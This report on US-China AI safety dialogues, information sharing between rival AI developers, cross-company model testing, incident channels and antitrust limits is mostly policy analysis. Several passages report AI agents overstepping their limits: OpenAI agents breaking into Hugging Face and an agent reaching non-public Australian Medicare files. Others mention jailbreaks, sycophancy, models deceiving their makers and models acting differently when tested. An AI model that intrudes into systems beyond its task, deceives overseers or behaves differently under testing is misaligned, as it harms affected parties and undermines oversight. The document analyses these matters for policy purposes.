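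| Changed practice | A developer starts a test or accepts a limit, and its staff or documents trace this to the dialogue instead of a law, an incident or a customer |

The evidence that these dialogues have improved understanding is mostly testimony from participants. Samm Sacks told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that the dialogues she attends convey "a sense of shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan, the retired general from the Thailand group, said his Chinese counterparts see their country as the underdog but now consider AI too important not to discuss. Both are credible, but both chose to keep attending, and neither can easily separate the effect of the talks from that of the news. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, would have worried Chinese experts even without the talks.

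### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The fullest record of jointly agreed wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first in October 2023. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

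| Meeting | Who took part | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Mostly academics | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of developers' AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Academics, Chinese policy figures, some Chinese company staff | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers about these abilities |
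| Venice, September 2024 | Academics and former officials, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | Emergency agreements between states, evidence of safety from developers of the most capable models, independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Academics, including leaders of Chinese research institutes | Checks by developers and outsiders before release, red lines that others can verify, research on systems that are safe by design |

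The Beijing meeting had the clearest link to developers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed its statement, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trained large models, helped host it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed none of the four statements. Most signatories could advise a developer but not decide when it released a model.

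Two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The timing suggests that the meeting may have influenced Zhipu, but the company might well have signed anyway, because the British and South Korean governments had organised the commitments and most of the other signatories had sent nobody to Beijing.

The Beijing statement probably helped to spread the phrase "red lines", which later became common in discussions of AI policy. But China's premier, Li Qiang, had already spoken at Davos that January about red lines that AI must not cross, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. The scientists may have chosen the phrase partly because Chinese officials were already comfortable with it. They added a specific list that a tester could begin to work from.

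No leading developer is known to have adopted the scientists' target of spending a third of its AI research budget on safety. Several now publish safety frameworks close to what the scientists requested, but Anthropic published its first in September 2023, a month before the scientists first met.

The most promising case of changed practice is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains models. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Singer does not credit any dialogue for this work. The laboratory helped host the Shanghai dialogue, but it published its first major report on these risks in the same month, so the work had begun before the meeting.

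Staff of rival companies have also agreed on the wording of technical standards. In April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental standards body, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote or reviewed them alongside people from Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group. Ant Group employees wrote most of one standard. The other includes five tests for "excessive agency", meaning a system's ability to take actions with unintended consequences. The standards were closer to engineers' daily work than the scientists' statements were, but a company that helps write a test doesn't have to run it.

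### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level", which is the boldest claim made for unofficial dialogue.

The order of events fits his claim. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In May 2024, Shanahan's own group was in Thailand discussing military AI. By the time the presidents met, experts from both countries had spent years learning which phrases the other side would accept.

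Official events also fit this sequence, though. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. That same month, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American promise. An American official who wanted a sentence about human control could have taken it from American policy without consulting the dialogues' participants.

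Concordia AI credits the official talks, writing in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the Geneva session "produced" the nuclear agreement later that year. Singer says the same session failed to deliver meaningful progress. They can both be right if Geneva achieved little on civilian AI risks but kept officials in contact. However, Concordia AI offers no more evidence than Shanahan about how the sentence reached the presidents.

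Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that participants in unofficial dialogues, including the scientists' series, already discuss many of the technical issues. She claims no results for these talks and does not mention the nuclear statement. This is only weak evidence that the talks did not contribute to the statement, since Chinese scholars may prefer to give their president the credit for an agreement.

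The statement also required little of Biden or Xi. Neither wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, and both could agree to it without dismantling a weapon or admitting an inspector. It resembles the treaties that states keep because they would have acted the same way without them. Biden, who was about to leave office, also had reason to want a visible result from his last meeting with Xi.

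"Only possible" is a strong claim about what would have happened without the dialogues. Suppose the statement had a 60% chance with the dialogues and a 40% chance without them, and that the dialogues never made it less likely. Then in 40 of every 60 cases where the statement appeared, it would have appeared anyway, so the chance that it depended on the dialogues is one third. In general, this chance is 1 − *q*/*p*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of the statement with and without the dialogues. Shanahan's claim is true only if *q* is close to zero, which is hard to believe of a promise that the United States had already made on its own.

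It is easier to accept the weaker claim that informal discussions "helped tee up" the agreement, in NPR's paraphrase. Years of talk could plausibly have reassured Chinese officials that the sentence was not a trap. Minutes from the dialogues or a Chinese negotiator's recollections would make that case much stronger.

Even if unofficial dialogues deserve full credit for the statement, that would not mean they made practice at an AI company safer, because the statement dealt with decisions by governments. It also left most of the military question open, since a human could still make the final decision on the advice of a faulty model. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Sun Chenghao, also of the Tsinghua centre, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed controls.

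### An official who used the dialogues

Sarah Beran's account of the effort to restart military talks is better evidence of influence, because she was in government at the time and describes how ideas that American officials floated in unofficial dialogues moved into formal negotiations. She told NPR that the ideas covered the level and topics of the talks, which Biden and Xi agreed to restart in 2023.

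Her account shows that dialogues can help officials find terms for something both governments may already want, though not that the talks would have stayed frozen without them. The arrangement has at least lasted. A group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and another discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, a problem that talks with China could not have solved.

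Beran also described how governments influence unofficial dialogues. She is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and said before the September 2026 summit that the committee would use whatever the two presidents said about AI as an opening for its next unofficial meeting. Organisers often choose subjects that governments already favour, so an idea that governments adopt after a dialogue may have come from the governments themselves.

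Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an unofficial economic dialogue, told NPR that such talks give policy circles "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and likely reactions. He said they can gain time and help prepare for new contacts, but don't fill what he saw as a vacuum of leadership.

### From Geneva to an incident channel

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 stalled because the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. Washington refused to trade chips for safety promises, according to Singer.

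In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try talks again. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The talks took about four months to begin. On September 20, Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks.

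According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during that month's round of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led it, are senior economic officials with access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about uncontrolled AI, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

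Later that week, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and talk again in November. The Chinese account was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House prefers the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Kelly and colleagues point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met.

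There is no public evidence that Bessent took the idea for the channel from a dialogue, although unofficial experts could claim some credit for it. In May, Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and on September 3, 17 days before Bessent made his offer, she proposed that relevant agencies name emergency contact points. But crisis lines are a familiar idea from the Cold War, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had given both governments a practical reason to want one.

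Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring the talks closer to developers' work than they have been before. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this subject.

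Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times described a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

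Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the meeting mentioned the agreement. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

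The understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, so it could matter more than the 2024 statement, but it is also vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The two rules would have very different effects on an army that uses AI to pick targets. If the governments disagree later, they have only Bessent's interview and a general Chinese summary to consult.

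China and the United States scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Three days before that date, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still proposing developers' duties before release as the next topic. No outcome was public by early December.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found that official statements about the incident channel did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would require an alert or what either side should do afterwards. The two governments may have settled some of this privately.

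If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers, the company's engineers would probably notice first. They would need to know whether to tell the US government, and someone there would have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to use the channel. A Chinese official would then have to answer, believe that the intrusion was an accident and reach the hospital before the agent did more damage. Xiao calls part of this problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to manage a crisis.

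Experts at a Brookings event in October suggested starting small. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with discussions of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would let officials practise without giving away secrets, but it would not test whether either side will admit to an incident that nobody else has noticed.

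### How much reached developers

The public record contains some shared wording and several official agreements, but no well-documented case of a developer changing its safety practice because of an unofficial dialogue. Zhipu's signature and the Shanghai laboratory's tests may be such cases, but both have other good explanations. The 2023 company meetings in Geneva may also have had an effect, but no published account traces a particular test or release decision to them.

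One reason is that few dialogues have tried to change a specific practice. The scientists addressed much of their advice to governments, and the military groups focused on weapons. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a more direct approach, in which technical exchanges could help both sides test for loss of control, or for models that behave differently once they recognise a test, without requiring either side to accept a binding limit. If companies send engineers to such meetings, the engineers could bring back better tests.

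Useful cooperation can also happen without a meeting. According to Xiao, an open-source model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The defenders could use the model because Z.ai had already published it.

Defenders of unofficial dialogue can reply that quiet influence leaves little public trace. A Chinese developer that adopted a foreign rival's test would have good reasons to present the test as its own idea, and so would an American company that learned something in Beijing. Xiao writes that experts need to meet without fear of political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their companies, but the confidentiality that makes them willing to talk also hides evidence of what the talks achieved.

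The reply is reasonable for a single dialogue but becomes weaker as the number of dialogues grows. Suppose a dialogue that changed a developer's practice had a 30% chance of leaving a clear public trace within a few years. If only the two frontier-safety dialogues in Concordia AI's count had succeeded, there would be a 49% chance of seeing no trace of either. If all eight had succeeded, that chance would fall to about 6%. The 30% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the traces are independent, but it suggests that a lack of public traces is compatible with a few successes and unlikely if successes were frequent.

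Convenors could learn more about whether a dialogue changes safety practice without exposing any company. They could ask each participant in confidence, before the first session and again a year later, whether it runs a particular test, and ask the same questions of similar companies that did not attend. If the participants changed and the others did not, there would be much better evidence that the dialogue caused the change. Convenors could publish only the totals, or keep the answers sealed for five years, by which time the models would be obsolete.

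## Exchanging safety information between rival developers

Rival developers can also change each other's safety practice by sharing what they learn, without a convenor or a regulator. For example, a researcher at Anthropic might discover a jailbreak, a prompt that makes Claude ignore its safeguards. The same prompt may work on OpenAI's models. If the researcher shares it with OpenAI, the company can block it before criminals find it.

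Companies can exchange at least five kinds of information like this.

| Information | What the recipient can do with it | What the sender gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak | Check its own models and block the attack | Where its own defences failed |
| Threat reports on attackers and their methods | Look for the same people among its own users | How it spots attackers |
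| Incident notices | Contain the damage and keep the evidence | An admission that could end up in court |
| Test methods | Run a better test | Which dangers it is worried about |
| Results of testing the recipient's model | Fix weaknesses its own staff missed | How its testers work |

### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

Rival developers exchange safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early on, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard when Anthropic published several jailbreaks or OpenAI published a misuse report. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information privately, after about a year of work with their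 technical experts and lawyers.

The agreement covers flaws in advanced models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, meaning unauthorized attempts to access or manipulate a model. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attackers, designing tests and creating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. This limit is hard to enforce because a company that learned how a rival tests for hacking skills could use the same tests to make its own model a better programmer, and the rival would struggle to prove it.

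By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", questions about biology or hacking that a researcher and an attacker might both ask. In May, the Forum said that shared information had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. This is closer to a demonstrated change in developers' practice than anything from the unofficial dialogues, but it is the organisation's own account of its first year and doesn't identify any flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it.

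The agreement is not public. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the members enforce it. Nor do they know what would happen to a member that took its rivals' warnings and sent none of its own, though exclusion would be an obvious penalty.

Only the six members receive the information. That leaves out Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers but has not said which ones.

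Chinese companies have particular reason to doubt that they will be included in these exchanges. The Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation makes cyber threats worse, and that efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless distillation was addressed (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law. Forum members share information about people who try to get into their models, so a company such as Moonshot is currently more likely to be the subject of a warning than to receive one.

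A Forum member can still contact an excluded developer directly to share its own discoveries. If Microsoft found a flaw in open-source software that DeepSeek also uses, it could write to DeepSeek's security team after checking the export rules. Microsoft should not pass on what it learned from another member, because that company shared the information only with Forum members.

### Testing each other's models

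In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users who wanted to cause harm. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

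OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak resistance tests. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false claims but also gave fewer useful answers than OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

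These results are not a fair ranking, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew less about how to get the best performance from its rival's. The scenarios were artificial, and the models did not behave exactly as they would for customers because some safeguards had been relaxed. The exercise also came too late to affect a release, since both companies had chosen models already on the market. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

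With a second team's results, developers can estimate roughly how many flaws both teams have missed, which the first team cannot do alone. Suppose Anthropic finds 50 flaws in a Claude model, OpenAI finds 40 in the same model, and 20 are on both lists. OpenAI found 20 of Anthropic's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The two teams have found 70 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The two companies did not make this calculation in 2025, and they would need to compare complete lists to do it.

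OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed testing each other's models again, but no second round is known to have taken place. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a new agreement. According to Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and neither company would have kept the other's data. The promise about data would presumably have eased fears of distillation, since a tester collects thousands of a rival model's answers. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that lawyers had discussed the terms earlier in the year, and that the terms excluded unreleased models. This exclusion would have left the new tests with the same main weakness as the first round.

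Later coverage conflicts on whether the negotiations continued. On September 22, Rai described them as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. Both drew on the same original report, which relied on unnamed people, so neither is conclusive. OpenAI said that month that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but that work might not include testing each other's models.

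An outside company could start sharing safety information with some Chinese developers without negotiating access. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a rival could test them on its own computers, send DeepSeek the results privately a month before publishing them, and ask for nothing in return. DeepSeek would not have to let anyone in or reveal any secrets, and the rival could tell from its reply whether it wanted to hear more.

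### Telling someone that an AI agent entered their system

A company also needs to warn people outside the industry when one of its models gets into their computers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about it for nearly three months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
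|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent reached the files | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learned of it | 44 to 74 |
| September 10 | OpenAI told the Australian government | 84 |

The 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

A standing incident contact on each side could have shortened the notification delay, because OpenAI would not have had to work out which Australian agency was responsible or whether its message had reached the right people. But even if OpenAI had called within two days of finding out, Australia would still have waited between 46 and 76 days. To shorten that wait, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents, such as an alarm when one of them opens a site unrelated to its task.

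A contact could help with detection only if the victim notices something and knows whom to call. If the portal's staff had noticed odd traffic in June and traced it to OpenAI, they could have called the company and asked it to check its logs. A contact should therefore accept questions as well as send warnings.

Some delay in notification may be reasonable, because a company needs time to establish what its agent did, and a premature account may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns against reporting deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause. The company could address this concern by sending two messages. The first, sent within a day or two, would state which system the agent entered, when, whether the activity has stopped and whom to call. The full explanation could follow weeks later. OpenAI's lawyers might still object to the first message as an admission, so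 the parties should agree on its wording before an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal incident reporting, which usually goes to an authority because a law requires it, from voluntary information sharing. It thinks near misses suit voluntary sharing better, and that companies will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a duty to report. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October 2026 that interested countries start a pilot for sharing serious failures and near misses, as aviation does. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, neither the United States nor China had signed the wider international statement behind the initiative, so direct contacts will matter for some time.

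### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law limits what competing companies can discuss, even for the sake of safety. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* uses the example of four carmakers to explain the difference between independent decisions and agreements. Each carmaker can decide independently to add a safety feature before it launches its next car, but if all four agree not to build a faster car for several years, they may be breaking the law.

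Agreements about the pace of AI development resemble the second case. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat them as a restriction on output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of some joint research, offers only partial protection.

Agreements about quality are risky too. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes European carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Developers that write a safety standard together could make the same mistake if they treated its minimum as a maximum. The standard should say that every company remains free to test longer or build stronger safeguards.

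Warnings about attacks carry much less antitrust risk, because a company that receives one can fix its product without agreeing to compete less. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that they did not expect properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information to raise antitrust problems. But AI companies still find the law unclear in places, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information they may share, especially about distillation. Two rivals can probably share information about a suspicious customer safely, but the risk rises if they then agree to refuse that customer's business.

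The table gives a rough ordering. A court would look at the details of each exchange, and the law in other countries differs.

| Exchange between competitors | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak or software flaw | Low | Each company fixes its own product |
| Signs of an attack in progress | Low | The companies remain free to respond as they choose |
| Methods for testing a model | Low to moderate | A shared method can turn into a limit on quality |
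| Results from an unreleased model | Moderate to high | They reveal a future product and perhaps its timing |
| A promise to delay a release if a rival does too | High | The companies restrict output together |
| An agreement not to add a costly safeguard | High | The companies fix quality together |

Antitrust law makes it harder for developers to reassure each other that they will both test. In the earlier example, each of two developers wanted to run a six-week test if it was at least two-thirds sure that the other would too. The easiest way to provide that assurance is for one chief executive to tell the other, "We will wait if you will," but that statement is also the most likely to draw an antitrust court's attention. A company can instead publish its own testing policy without conditions. It loses the chance to bargain, but its rivals still learn what it intends to do.

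### The waiver and the lawsuit

Dario Amodei saw the legal problem when he proposed pacing frontier AI development in September 2026. He wanted the American government to mediate safety discussions between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

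The politicians who could grant a waiver were hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies escape antitrust law to work together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes much further than a waiver for certain conversations, and makes it easier for opponents to say that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. Mistral had already accused unnamed incumbents of using the moment to entrench their position, according to The Indian Express.

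The White House Accord, which six companies signed on September 29, has a clause on regular meetings. A company could cite the clause to show that the government wanted such meetings. But a voluntary agreement cannot suspend the Sherman Act. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, a customer could still sue, and only an act of Congress could reliably remove that risk.

On September 18, 11 days before the Accord, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a joint slowdown would give them less for their money.

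Huamani reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the events of September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules, but they reject a private agreement. The complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

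The legal principle behind that phrase dates back to at least 1978, when the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told Clubic that the AI companies had put themselves in a difficult position by what they said. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why the companies made it. Bergmayer thought the companies could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence of that work.

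David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view, arguing that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He also thinks such an agreement would be protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, companies that jointly developed a test for dangerous behaviour might argue that the test was useless unless each agreed to complete it before a release.

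Lawrence's argument is much stronger for that kind of project than for a bare agreement to slow down, which serves no larger project. Bergmayer's view on this point is similar. The plaintiffs also face the difficulty of proving that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay on the same day may show only that they share an opinion.

The case has not yet reached those questions. SpaceXAI asked to be separated from the other defendants and tried to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16 in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling was procedural, and the suit was still a proposed class action.

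In the same month, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they want a California court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. A developer can thus be sued both for agreeing to slow down and for carrying on. Slowing down on its own would be the safest response to both lawsuits, but it would also put the developer at the greatest disadvantage to its rivals.

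### Precautions and what they cost

Companies can reduce the legal risk of talking to each other, but most precautions also make the exchange slower or less useful.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A competition lawyer in the room | Talk drifting towards prices, pace or release dates | Fees, and engineers who say less |
| A neutral intermediary | Rivals seeing each other's plans or customer data | Delay, and another place from which secrets can leak |
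| Written limits on subjects and uses | Safety information helping a product team | New dangers may fall outside the agreed list |
| Only safety and security staff attend | Sales and product staff coordinating | The people who decide on releases may never hear the warning |
| Each company decides alone how to respond | A court inferring a joint decision | Nobody gets a promise that rivals will do the same |

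The Frontier Model Forum has written limits on what members share and how they may use it, and it designed its legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But the industry funds it, so a distrustful developer might prefer a university or a security organisation in a third country. Either could remove the sender's name from a warning before passing it on.

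Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to create a new intermediary, a safety standards body without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Supervision by a federal agency helps protect FINRA from antitrust claims, and a body that three rivals run by themselves would lack that protection.

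The precautions should depend on the subject. A warning to a rival about an attack in progress may arrive too late if a security engineer has to wait for a lawyer, so lawyers should approve a short template in advance that engineers can send themselves. A meeting to compare test methods can wait until a lawyer is free to attend. If someone at the meeting mentions a release date, the others should object, leave if the discussion continues, and keep a record of having done so, because a court may treat silence as agreement.

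## Writing a voluntary commitment that can be checked

A developer that publishes its own testing policy avoids most of the antitrust risk of bargaining with a rival, and it doesn't have to let in an inspector or answer to a foreign ministry. But rivals and critics can rely on the policy only if they can tell when the company has broken it. A developer can test the wording by giving the policy and everything else it has published to two strangers who disagree about AI, then asking each whether the company kept its word. If they can give different answers in good faith, the wording is too vague.

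The drafters have to settle who makes the promise, which models it covers, what the company will do and by when, what evidence it will publish, who may see the unpublished evidence, and how the company can change the text. Developers have handled these points differently in four well-known texts.

Seven American companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to a longer text at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces that text. Chinese companies signed their own AI Safety Commitments that December, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the Seoul text. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But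 Voluntary* quotes much of it.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same seven, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
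| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any then released | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Advanced models, with a separate line on open-source projects | "Frontier models" |
| Act promised | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders, among other promises | Set danger thresholds; hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Red-teaming, internal safety structures, protection of data and infrastructure | Four layers of controls and audits |
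| Date | No deadline | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | None reported | None at first |
| Evidence to publish | A report on each significant new model | The framework, and how the company carries it out, minus sensitive details | Models' capabilities and limits | No audit reports |
| Who may look | Outside red-teamers | "Trusted actors", including the home government | Government and public, through what the company discloses | An auditor the company hires; a board committee |
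| How it can change | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | The company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons | No procedure reported | Companies meet regularly to write standards |

### Wording that a wary developer might accept

A developer that thinks foreigners use safety to hold it back won't want its name below a rival's or on a foreign government's document. It may accept the same words in a text of its own, or in one from an industry body in its own country. The commitment should also still apply after a reorganisation. xAI signed both the Seoul commitments and the Accord, but by December 2026 the White House was listing SpaceX as the signatory. Adding "and any company that takes over its model development" would prevent an argument over whether the commitment covers the new owner.

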